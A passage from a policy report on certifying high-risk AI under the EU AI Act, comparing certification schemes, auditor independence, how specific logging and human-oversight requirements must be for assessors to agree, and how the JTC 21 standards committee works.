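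The wording has not become much more exact in the criteria that IEEE publishes. The 2022 accountability criteria still call for a "suitable and sufficient" governance framework and "adequate" records. The published specification leaves out a second level of more detailed criteria. These may well be better, but a buyer who sees the certificate can't check them in the specification.

The scoring now has a scale, but its labels are circular. A score of 3 means that the product "meets baseline requirements", which doesn't help an assessor who is unsure what the baseline is. IEEE bases the overall score on an "aggregate" of lower-level goals and gives no formula. Suppose the emergency-call system gets these scores for oversight:

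| Lower-level goal (invented for illustration) | Score |
|---|---|
| Explanation screen | 5 |
| Written protocol for intervening | 5 |
| Staff training | 4 |
| Lines of responsibility | 4 |
| Handlers correct wrong proposals in time | 1 |

The system passes with an average score of 3.8, but it fails badly if the lowest score decides the result. It could also fail under the rule about critical findings, but one assessor might call the last score critical while another might record it as an area for improvement. For a safety function, the lowest score should decide the result, because good training records can't compensate for handlers who miss the errors.

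The separate certifier is an improvement, since a second person may notice that the assessor was too generous. However, the certifier works mainly from a document that the company wrote with the assessor's help. IEEE lists evidence such as screenshots, architecture diagrams, meeting minutes, process definitions and organisational charts. None of the four phases, as IEEE describes them, includes a step in which an assessor or certifier operates the product.

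In the accountability suite, the criterion on errors comes closest to a practical test. The company must measure how quickly it can carry out its emergency response, such as a "red button" procedure, and provide test records. An assessor could use the records to see how long the software takes to stop, though the criterion sets no maximum time. Only another line or two would be needed to extend the criterion to wrong proposals.

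#### Uptake

The first pilot took place at Wiener Stadtwerke, a public service company owned by the City of Vienna. According to IEEE's European office, Vienna later became the first city to earn the mark. The IEEE Standards Association announced that 167 people in 28 countries had become authorised assessors by November 2024. This shows interest in the training but is a poor guide to how many products have passed. IEEE has a public registry of certified products but gives no total on its main page about the certification.

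In 2026, IEEE began licensing its lead assessors to do a lighter review, after which a product can carry an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification. The cheaper review may suit a small company that wants to find its weaknesses, but a procurement officer could easily mistake this logo for the certification logo.

### Certifying the organisation

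The most widely discussed AI certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews it uses to govern its AI. An outside certification body audits this system.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, describes the certification of Suprema, a Korean company whose devices use biometric data to decide whether to open a door. The certificate covers the AI in several product lines, and the auditor examined policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices. Lagonsin notes that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs. A buyer can learn from the certificate that Suprema has a system for managing risk, but not how often a device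 admits the wrong person.

One of the standard's controls requires the organisation to record events at least while the system is in use, and to decide at which other stages of its life cycle to do so. An auditor could ask to see a log and would notice if there wasn't one. But the standard doesn't list the fields a log should contain, so a log that recorded only outages could satisfy the control. An organisation can also exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion. For oversight, an auditor would typically look at written responsibilities and training records and interview staff, but none of this would measure how many errors the staff catch.

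A management system can still improve a product indirectly. If the ambulance service reviews complaints every month and someone has to follow them up, it may discover the problem with slurred speech sooner. A company with 30 AI systems can also cover them all with one audit, whereas product testing would require 30 full tests.

#### Rules for the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, explains that it builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and is meant to ensure that certification bodies are competent to assess AI.

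The contents page of the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) lists clauses on auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, outside experts, remote audits and surveillance after certification. It also lists a mandatory annex on audit time, which could be one of the more useful parts because an auditor with only a day to cover a whole company can do little more than read policies. Judging by these headings, the standard governs how auditors audit a management system and doesn't make product testing part of the audit.

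The certification market is growing. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in July that the accounting firm Aprio had gained accreditation, meaning that another body had checked its competence to certify. In October, Global ACI, an association of accreditation bodies, announced in *ISO Survey 2025* that the annual count of management system certificates includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time.

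### Schemes that examine a product

UL Solutions, an American company best known for testing electrical products, certifies AI products under a document called UL 3115. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026, one for an energy management system from Qcells and the other for a smart building platform called Omniconn.

A product-level scheme fits Articles 12 and 14 better, since they are mainly product requirements. It is unclear whether UL tested the two products' logs, or whether their operators could spot a wrong output. A buyer would need to ask for the test report, because the certificate alone doesn't show either.

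An assessment catalogue is looser than a certification suite. It is a set of questions and criteria that different organisations can use in their own schemes. In November 2024, the IEEE Standards Association announced Joint Specification V1.0, a catalogue for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems that covers human agency and oversight. MISSION KI, a German national initiative, used it to develop its own quality and testing standards, and an IEEE working group, P8000, is turning it into a standard. Each organisation that applies the catalogue decides whether to test logs or overseers.

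| Scheme | What it examines | How it treats logs | How it treats overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product and the organisation behind it | The company supplies logs and records as evidence | Mostly documents; no required test of whether people catch errors |
| ISO/IEC 42001, with auditors who follow ISO/IEC 42006 | An organisation | The auditor may look at examples; no required fields | Policies, responsibilities, training records and interviews |
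| UL 3115 | A product | Unclear | Unclear |
| Joint Specification V1.0 | An AI system | Depends on who applies it | Covers oversight; testing depends on who applies it |

For the emergency-call system, the most useful requirement in these schemes is CertifAIEd's requirement to log every input. None of the schemes clearly requires a planted-error test.

### What a certificate cannot do

Unlike a cited harmonised standard, a certificate from any of these schemes does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Act's one exception for certificates covers only cybersecurity. If the Official Journal cites an EU cybersecurity certification scheme, a certificate under that scheme can support a presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

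IEEE's marketing can obscure this point by describing CertifAIEd as closely aligned with the AI Act and as a way to demonstrate "proactive compliance". The evidence file would probably help a provider prepare its technical documentation, and a market surveillance authority might find it informative. But the authority could still conclude that the logs were inadequate, and the provider couldn't use the certificate to shift the burden of proof.

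Certification also cannot make a vague criterion exact. If a criterion calls for "adequate" records, the certifier has to decide what is adequate, and the certificate shows only the decision. A buyer who sees two certified emergency-call products may wrongly assume that both keep similar logs. Certification can narrow the differences if the same few assessors discuss hard cases and publish their reasoning, but the added precision then comes from their shared interpretation, not from certification itself.

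Certificates also go out of date. IEEE acknowledges that its certification will become "progressively less effective" unless it keeps up with technology, law and practice. The product can change even faster. If the provider replaces its speech model a month after certification, the old results may not apply. A certificate should therefore name the version the assessor examined and the kinds of change that require a new assessment.

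### When the client pays the auditor

Under CertifAIEd's lighter scheme, IEEE charges the company $499 a year to list each assessed product and a one-off $2,999, minus the listing fee, to upgrade it to full certification. These sums are modest, but they make the company IEEE's customer. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation likewise chooses and pays its certification body. An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee to a more lenient competitor.

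The best evidence of how much this matters comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the figure was 59% according to independent measurements.

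For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also linked auditors' pay to accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

AI certification may be less corrupt than the Gujarat market was, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on it. But an audit can be superficial even when the auditor is honest. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, assessed the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and never inspected the business records or had the implants checked. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had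 deceived it. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits or examine devices, unless there were signs that something was wrong.

#### The replies

Defenders of certification can fairly reply that somebody has to pay for audits. Manufacturers also pay notified bodies, and public funding for every audit would be expensive. The main alternative for most Annex III systems is self-assessment, and even a somewhat lenient outside auditor might notice something the provider's own staff missed.

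They can also point to safeguards such as ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars certification bodies from selling advice on the management systems they certify and requires a two-year gap before someone who advised a client can audit it. Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers and can withdraw their accreditation. CertifAIEd separates the certifier from the assessor who helped the company prepare. These rules deal well with auditors reviewing their own work, but the client still chooses its auditor.

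The PIP case led to stronger rules. EU law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. An AI certifier could do something similar. It could place a call and ask for the log the next day, or send a few planted errors to a control room without warning the provider, as long as the calls were simulated and the ambulance service had agreed.

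Repeat checks could also help with conflicts of interest, as they did in Gujarat, but only if the criterion is exact enough for two assessors' results to be compared. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the particulates from the same chimney and show that the first figure was wrong. If one assessor gives the emergency-call system a 4 for "reasonable and proportionate" human review and another gives it a 2, nobody can tell whether the first was biased or read the words differently. If the criterion were the share of 59 planted errors that handlers caught, a second team could repeat the test, and a large difference between the results would need an explanation.

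## How specific a requirement must be for assessors to agree

The exactness that makes such repeat checks possible comes in degrees, and a more exact requirement is not always a better one.

### Five levels of specificity

A principle states an aim. A process requirement sets out steps the provider must follow, and an outcome requirement states the result those steps must achieve. A threshold sets a numerical limit for the result, and a test method specifies how to measure it and what evidence to keep.

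Each table shows a vague requirement for the emergency-call system, rewritten at every level. The figures are invented. The first table covers logging, and its "seven fields" are those of the minimum record described earlier: time, model version, input reference, output, confidence, handler's action and final priority.

| Level | Logging requirement | What an assessor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
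| Principle | The system shall log relevant events. | Only that the log seems reasonable. Another assessor may want the transcript as well. |
| Process | The provider shall choose the events to log from its risk analysis, record its reasons and review the list every year. | The provider has a list, reasons and a review date. The list may still be a bad one. |
| Outcome | An investigator shall be able to establish from the log how any call got its priority. | The log explains the calls the assessor tried. Assessors may differ on what counts as an explanation. |
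| Threshold | The log shall contain all seven fields for at least 99.9% of calls. | The log meets or misses a number, depending on how the assessor counts. |
| Test method and evidence | The assessor shall send 3,000 simulated calls through the release version at peak load and compare the log with the telephone exchange's list. The system passes if every call has all seven fields. The provider shall keep both lists. | The system passed or failed, and a second assessor can repeat the test. |

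The second is about oversight.

| Level | Oversight requirement | What an assessor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Call handlers shall be able to intervene effectively. | Only that intervention looks possible. |
| Process | The provider shall design the override controls with call handlers and document their comments. | The provider consulted handlers. It may have ignored them. |
| Outcome | A priority set by a handler shall replace the system's proposal, and only a person may change it afterwards. | The override worked on the calls the assessor tried. |
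| Threshold | The handler's priority shall reach the dispatch queue within two seconds in at least 99% of cases. | The software is fast enough, at whatever workload the assessor happened to use. |
| Test method and evidence | The assessor shall override 300 proposals at peak load. The system passes if all 300 changes reach the queue within two seconds and are still there five minutes later. The provider shall keep the timestamps from both systems. | The override passed or failed under known conditions. |

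Each threshold determines how many test cases are needed, by the same calculation as for planted errors. With 95% confidence, 300 successes in a row support a success rate above 99%, and 3,000 support a rate above 99.9%.

Assessors can disagree about whether a system meets a threshold if the standard doesn't specify a test method. Suppose a service handles a million calls a year, or about 2,740 a day, and its log fails completely for eight hours, leaving about 913 calls unrecorded. An assessor who counts over the year finds 0.09% of records missing and passes the system, while one who counts over that day finds a third missing and fails it.

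The requirements also cover less as they become easier to check. "Intervene effectively" could include noticing a wrong proposal and being confident enough to reject it, but from the third row onwards the oversight requirement covers only the change of priority. The standard would need a second requirement, such as a planted-error test, to cover whether people notice and reject wrong proposals.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

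The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two assessors give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

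Suppose two assessors review the same 100 files on emergency-call systems, and each passes 60. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a file with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both would fail it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the probability that they agree by chance, p_e, is 0.52. The table compares a pair who agree on 60 files with a pair who agree on 90.

| | Agree on 60 files | Agree on 90 files |
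|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 55 |
| Both fail | 20 | 35 |
| Only the first assessor passes | 20 | 5 |
| Only the second assessor passes | 20 | 5 |
| κ | (0.60 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.17 | (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.79 |

The first pair agreed on 60 files, only eight more than would be expected if their verdicts were unrelated. A common scale rates the first pair's agreement as "poor" and the second pair's as "good". *Making Quality Health Websites a National Public Health Priority* used that scale and set targets of 0.80 for yes-or-no criteria and 0.61 for criteria scored on four points. The second pair would narrowly miss the yes-or-no target.

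Kappa can mislead when nearly every file passes. If two assessors each pass 95 of 100 files and agree on 92, κ is only 0.16, because chance would give agreement on about 90. If both pass every file, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. This happened on five of nine criteria in *A critical appraisal tool for interdisciplinary study designs*, even though the two raters agreed perfectly on all five.

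Most providers will probably pass their own products, so studies of AI Act assessments should report raw agreement as well as kappa. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports a similar measure for its panel of five experts, the share of expert pairs on the same side of the pass threshold, alongside a statistic like kappa.

### What studies of assessors have found

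No published study seems to have compared how certifiers or notified bodies assess the same real AI product under the AI Act. The closest study, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including some for emergency dispatch. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act, such as Article 12 or 14. Three people from a team of six lawyers, law graduates and law students scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

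The raters' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for ordered scores and more than two raters. Marino and colleagues call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. One credit-scoring file received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Raters disagreed most on data governance (Article 10) and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), rather than on logging or oversight.

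Some of this disagreement came from the raters rather than the wording of the law. One rater tended to score about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. Training can bring strict and lenient assessors closer together without a change to the requirement.

The experiment may overstate how well assessors would agree in practice, because the model was instructed to write breaches into about two thirds of the excerpts and the raters did not have to examine a working system. The raters also had no harmonised standard to work from, which may have lowered their agreement. Language models given the same task came close to the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten, scored within one point of the median expert score on all but seven files. Software that applies one interpretation of a requirement everywhere could make verdicts more uniform,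 but that interpretation could still be wrong.

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories. They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least where identifying AI-specific risks required domain judgement. The paper warns that agreement among people with the same professional background shows that their interpretation is consistent, but not that it is valid.

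#### Health apps

Health apps provide better evidence about real products. In *Testing and Iterative Improvement of the CEN ISO/TS 82304-2*, Frey, Matei and colleagues (2025) tested an app assessment based on a technical specification from CEN and ISO. Five organisations in five countries took part, and two of them assessed each app independently. They answered 69 scored questions with "yes", "no" or, for some questions, "not applicable". After each round, the assessors discussed their disagreements and the team revised the handbook, which set out what evidence was acceptable and what conditions an app had to meet for a "yes".

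| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps assessed | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Median agreement per question | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Questions with good agreement | 35% | 62% | 59% |
| Questions with poor agreement | 32% | 7% | 6% |

Frey and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable than kappa when nearly every verdict is the same. AC1 values can't be compared directly with kappa values. For the assessors above who each pass 95 files and agree on 92, AC1 would be 0.91 and kappa 0.16.

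Agreement improved a lot after the first revision of the handbook. Clearer instructions probably explain some of this, but the assessors had also had practice, and each round used different apps. The second revision made the handbook more rigorous but did not clearly improve agreement further. Even with a detailed handbook, assessors from different organisations still disagreed quite often.

#### Measured and judged items

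*Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit* found that three auditors at a chiropractic teaching clinic agreed more on items they could measure or count than on items they had to judge, as we would expect if exact wording helps. They agreed 82% of the time on 20 objective items (κ = 0.59) and 70% of the time on 41 subjective items (κ = 0.44). When they repeated the audit, their verdicts matched their own earlier ones 89% of the time on objective items and 82% of the time on subjective ones.

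Assessors can agree closely when rules specify what to measure and how. For *Physical and Environmental Accessibility of Dental Services for Persons with Disabilities*, four trained assessors visited Saudi health centres with a checklist that fixed definitions, dimensions and measuring techniques. In a pilot at five centres, they agreed on 92.7% of verdicts (κ = 0.889). Checking whether a log contains seven fields is closer to measuring a doorway than to measuring a call handler's judgement, which is much harder.

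### Why broad standards sometimes work better

The strongest evidence against detailed standards comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards. For example, a home should have a homelike environment, and staff should respect residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and with state rules added, most inspectors had to check over a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, expected the Australian standards to be unreliable but found them reliable.

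In about 50 Australian homes, an independent rater worked alongside the government team without conferring. The reliability coefficient for their total scores was 0.93, and they gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes. In Tennessee, two teams inspected the same 21 homes a day apart. The second team cited 25% of the breaches that the first had cited, although it found twice as many breaches in total.

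The Australian headline figure compares total scores, which two assessors can reach for different reasons, while the Tennessee figure counts only matching citations. When teams in New York and Massachusetts visited at the same time, 58% of the breaches cited were common to both. The gap between the Australian and American results is therefore smaller than it first appears, but it remains, because Australian agreement on individual standards was also high.

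Braithwaite and Braithwaite attended more than 100 inspections to find out why. American inspectors could not keep a thousand rules in mind, so they decided something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. One said they used about 10% of the rules repeatedly. Another team found dietary problems so serious that it had no time to check every dietary rule, so it marked them all as met and wanted a dietician to come back later. The detailed rules gave inspectors more discretion because they could choose which ones to apply. Australian teams could discuss the evidence on each of their 31 standards and had to explain their ratings to the home.

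This is a good argument for having few requirements but a weaker one for making them vague. The American rules were both more exact and far more numerous, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Braithwaite and Braithwaite do credit the breadth of the Australian standards, along with their lack of detailed protocols. But Australia also had conditions that most providers of high-risk AI will lack. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, and 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on them. An emergency-call provider that assesses itself may have nobody outside the company to discuss a doubtful case with.

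Later research also found that discussion helps assessors agree. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked 286 English hospital inspectors, who use broad standards and expert judgement, to rate ten short extracts from inspection reports. The researchers then used these ratings to simulate the majority verdicts of groups of five.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Individuals | Groups of five |
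|---|---|---|
| How good is the service? (four ratings) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Which area does the evidence concern? (five, including safety and leadership) | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The inspectors agreed much more on how good a service was than on which heading the evidence belonged under. AI assessors could disagree in the same way. If a log doesn't show whether the handler accepted a proposal, one assessor might record a logging failure and another an oversight failure. A scheme that scores each subject separately would then give different results for the same fault.

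In King County, Washington, food inspectors who visited premises together but scored them separately cited major violations differently in 60% of inspections. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial in which these joint visits increased the violations inspectors detected by 17% to 19% and appeared to reduce the variation between inspectors. Market surveillance authorities could copy this by having pairs of assessors examine a few AI systems together and score them separately.

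### What the JRC asked for in 2024

The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the 2024 policy brief mentioned earlier, sets out six qualities that the standards should have. They should:

- address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, where existing international standards tend to protect the organisation's own objectives;
- deal with AI systems and products over their whole life cycle;
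- be prescriptive and clear enough for providers to apply and assessors to check;
- apply across sectors, with extra requirements for particular sectors or types of system where necessary;
- reflect current techniques, including generative AI;
- fit together as a set.

On the third quality, the JRC warns that guidance alone cannot support a presumption of conformity, but that a standard with too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if the requirements are abstract or open. The nursing-home evidence supports the warning about too many requirements.

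The JRC accepts that no logging standard for all sectors can list every event. It suggests that one can still define a minimum set of information, including timestamps, versions, user actions and decisions, and some items specific to AI. The standard should also set requirements for drawing up a logging plan, with criteria for choosing events, and for implementing, testing and documenting the plan. This combination is close to the approach recommended earlier for the emergency-call log.

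The JRC wants oversight standards to set clear requirements for selecting, implementing and testing measures, leading to "verifiable outcomes", but it doesn't expect an exhaustive list of measures. Standards should define the criteria for testing whether oversight reduces risk, though the JRC doesn't ask for a universal pass mark. People should take part in those tests where necessary.

The drafts seem to provide only some of the detail assessors need to agree. In the contents page reproduced by iTeh Standards, the annex that maps the European logging draft to the Act comes directly after the documentation clause. Neither this draft nor the oversight draft has an annex with a test procedure, so any test method must be in the main clauses or in another document.

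The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for "an appropriate level of detail". It also calls for test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria, but only "where applicable", so a committee could argue that they don't apply to human oversight because it depends too much on context.

The standards bodies' own rules are stricter. The ISO/IEC drafting directives (2021) allow only requirements that someone can verify objectively, and they forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. The European bodies' drafting rules follow these directives closely. The ISO/IEC logging draft's requirement that time precision be "appropriate for the type of the event" seems to break the directives.

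### How much detail is too much

The main benefit of detail is that a provider can tell whether its product conforms before an assessor examines it. Without that, a presumption of conformity is of little use to the provider. Detail also makes results comparable. *MARLA* (2026), a proposed framework for learning from the Act's implementation, points out that someone has to turn each legal duty into a test or procedure, which takes legal, technical and domain expertise. If every operator does this alone, authorities will struggle to compare the results across companies and countries.

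There are four common objections, and they are not equally strong.

Detailed rules about design age quickly. A logging standard written around one model and one output would miss most of what an AI agent does. ISO/IEC's directives partly address this problem by calling for standards to specify performance instead of design whenever possible. In their example, a design requirement would give a table four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would set a test of its strength and stability. A logging standard could similarly require the system to detect any record that an administrator alters, and let the provider choose a hash chain or something better. Such a rule could outlast several generations of software. According to the directives, however, performance tests can be long and expensive.

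*Specific requirements fit some sectors badly.* A confidence score makes sense for a system that classifies calls but may not exist for one that writes text. Two seconds is a reasonable time for an override to reach a dispatch queue, but that limit is irrelevant to exam marks. This objection applies to many numbers, but much less to a shared method of measurement.

*Detailed requirements burden small firms.* In round 3 of the health app study, developers took a median of nine hours to prepare their evidence, and a quarter of them took more than 27 hours. Most were companies with fewer than 50 staff. Estimates for AI Act assessments that Marino and colleagues cite go up to two and a half days and €7,500 for each system. Vague rules also cost money, because a small firm has to pay someone to interpret them and may still guess wrong. The JRC expects clear requirements to reduce effort and uncertainty,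 especially for small companies. Detail probably hurts small firms most when it is spread over hundreds of separate requirements.

The most serious objection to exact tests is that they reward box-ticking, because they give the provider an exact target. A company could spend months making overrides faster while its handlers stop reading the proposals, and assessors would all agree that the system passes. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare this kind of error to a 13-inch ruler marked as 12 inches, which gives everyone who uses it the same wrong answer. High agreement is necessary for a fair assessment, but a standard also has to measure something that affects the people it is meant to protect.

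### Fixing the test and letting the provider choose the number

As a compromise, the general standard could specify the test method and the required evidence, let each provider declare and justify a threshold, and leave common thresholds to sector-specific standards.

Existing drafting practice allows for most of this. ISO/IEC's directives call for a separate document on any test method that applies to two or more types of product, so that each product standard can refer to it. ISO/IEC's *FprEN ISO 17007* (2025), a guide to writing documents for conformity assessment, also treats requirements, test methods and assessment rules as distinct. A general oversight standard could explain how to time an override, and an ambulance standard could set the maximum time.

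If the general standard fixes the workload, the number of overrides and when the timing of each override starts and stops, two assessors in different countries should get nearly the same measurements for each product. They could then disagree only about whether the maximum time each provider declares is acceptable. For example, one emergency-call provider might declare two seconds and another ten. The second may justify ten seconds on the grounds that a human dispatcher takes at least thirty to assign an ambulance. That would be convincing for a control room that works this way, but not for one where software assigns the ambulance at once. The provider therefore has to state the conditions under which the justification holds, and should repeat them in the instructions for use.

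This improves on a requirement for "timely" intervention. An authority can reject the ten-second figure without repeating the test, and a buyer can compare the two products because both providers measured the same thing.

Letting providers declare their own values also has a weakness, because a provider can declare whatever its product already achieves. Buyers may avoid a product with a poor figure, but a person who calls an ambulance cannot choose the control room. ISO/IEC's directives let suppliers state their own values for some characteristics, as long as the standard specifies how to measure and state them, but not for health and safety requirements. By that principle, the provider of an emergency-call system should not choose its own safety threshold.

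The compromise can therefore be permanent only for lower-stakes matters, such as how quickly a log search returns a result. For emergency calls, it is a stopgap until a sector standard sets the number. The directives' exception mentions only health and safety, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a hiring system that could wrongly reject people because of their sex or nationality. A separate problem is whether anyone has the expertise and legitimacy to set these numbers.

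### Which matters suit a universal number

Some numbers could apply to nearly every high-risk system now.

| Matter | Universal number? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time format | Yes: one international format, with the time zone | It costs almost nothing and prevents ambiguity everywhere |
| Decisions about people that have a core record | Yes: all of them, with any gap reported | Nobody can investigate a decision that left no record |
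| Altered records that the integrity check detects | Yes: every one in the test | A check that misses some alterations protects nobody |
| Precision of timestamps | No | One second suits a call but is too coarse for a fast sensor |
| Retention beyond the Act's six months | No | Harms emerge, and legal claims expire, at different times |
| Overrides that take effect | Yes: every one in the test | An override that sometimes fails is dangerous in any sector |
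| Statistical confidence behind a claimed rate | Yes: 95%, for example | It concerns the strength of the evidence, which can be the same everywhere |
| Time allowed for a person to react | No | The time before harm ranges from seconds to weeks |
| Alerts or cases per person | No | Cases differ in length and difficulty |
| Wrong outputs that overseers may miss | No | The acceptable share depends on the harm each one does |

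Most of the numbers that apply to every system concern whether evidence exists and whether a control works at all. The other numbers depend on how much harm a delay or mistake can do, and a committee writing a general standard has no good way to set one value for both ambulances and exam marks.

Before publishing a clause, JTC 21 could test whether it is exact enough by giving the same 100 files to assessors in two countries, collecting independent verdicts and calculating κ. If each assessor passed 60 files and they agreed on 90, the 95% confidence interval for κ would run from about 0.67 to 0.91. With only 20 files and the same rates, it would run from about 0.5 to 1, which is too wide to be much use.

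The health app assessors needed almost nine hours per app to answer 81 questions. If assessing the logging and oversight clauses alone took an hour per file, the whole exercise would take 200 hours of work and could run during a twelve-week public enquiry. Where the verdicts differed, the assessors could explain how each had read the clause, and the committee would know which words to replace.

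## Who can write detailed standards and keep them current

A trial like that takes 200 hours of assessors' time, and JTC 21 would have to find people willing to donate it. The committee relies on volunteers, whose employers usually pay for their time. The Danish standards body provides its secretariat.

### How JTC 21 reaches agreement

Most experts join through a national standards body. Each body gathers its country's companies, public authorities and interest groups in a "mirror committee", which agrees on a single national position (High-Level Forum on Standardisation, 2024). An ambulance service that wants an exact time limit therefore has to persuade the software companies in its own country before that country will vote for the proposal.

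In the working groups, an editor circulates a draft, members comment, and the editor proposes an answer to each comment. Anyone who dislikes an answer can file a reconsideration request, which the group then discusses. According to ETUC, the risk management group was working through more than 400 of these requests in late 2025. The draft that at the time covered logging, transparency and human oversight together had two review meetings, on 7 and 9 January 2026.

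Standards bodies define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues, so a draft doesn't need unanimous support. Even so, the need for consensus makes it hard to agree on numbers. If a draft requires an override to reach the dispatch queue within two seconds, a supplier whose product takes ten has good reason to keep objecting. Hardly anyone will object to "without undue delay", so the vague phrase stays in.

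How detailed a standard is also depends on who helps draft it. At the committee's November 2025 plenary, which had about 200 registered participants, Commission officials said the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. A clause on automation bias needs psychologists who have run experiments like the mammogram study, but few of them have an employer who will pay for months of drafting meetings.

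The European Commission monitors the drafting closely but does not write the standards. It told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail of the technical requirements. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not support the Act's article on quality management, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense, and it sent the cybersecurity draft back for extensive rewriting.

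Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under it, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's "competence or resources". That last criterion is hard to apply to human oversight, because a rule that a control room must have one trained person for every seven alerts an hour is about resources.

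JTC 21 could avoid part of the problem by including people in the product test. The standard would then require representative handlers, working at a declared workload, to correct a given share of planted errors. The Commission presumably can't apply the criterion rigidly anyway, since EN 18286 is entirely about how an organisation manages quality.

### Who takes part

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed the committee in spring 2025 and received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

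That conclusion depends on the quarter of those surveyed who did not answer. If 74 of the 146 respondents belonged to those groups and all 49 non-respondents worked in industry, the groups' true share would be 38%. ETUC, whose newsletter reported the response rate, cautions that nobody can guarantee the sample is representative. The "independents" category could also include consultants whose main client sells AI.

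Headcount is a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work. The EU gives these three organisations and ETUC about €4.2 million a year in total for standards on every subject, while a large technology company can assign several full-time employees to AI standards alone.

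#### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the standards work and that the public couldn't see who was writing rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

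The group had already asked about a February 2024 plenary that Microsoft hosted at its Dublin office with the Irish standards body. The European Commission (2025) answered that Microsoft was one active participant among many, public and private. Hosting a meeting is weak evidence of influence on the text, but outsiders have no minutes to check.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not hold the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission also rejected the complainant's proposal to copy the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose knowledge the committee needs. That need is a good reason to include the companies, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know which ones they are.

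A better argument for confidentiality is that an engineer may be more willing to admit that their employer's override button is slow if nobody outside will hear of it. But the same engineer can weaken the clause on override times without anyone outside noticing.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with meaningfully reviewing the standards before approval. She also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and makes non-binding suggestions. The decision clears only the Commission, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies, and it does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced.

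### What the October 2025 measures skip

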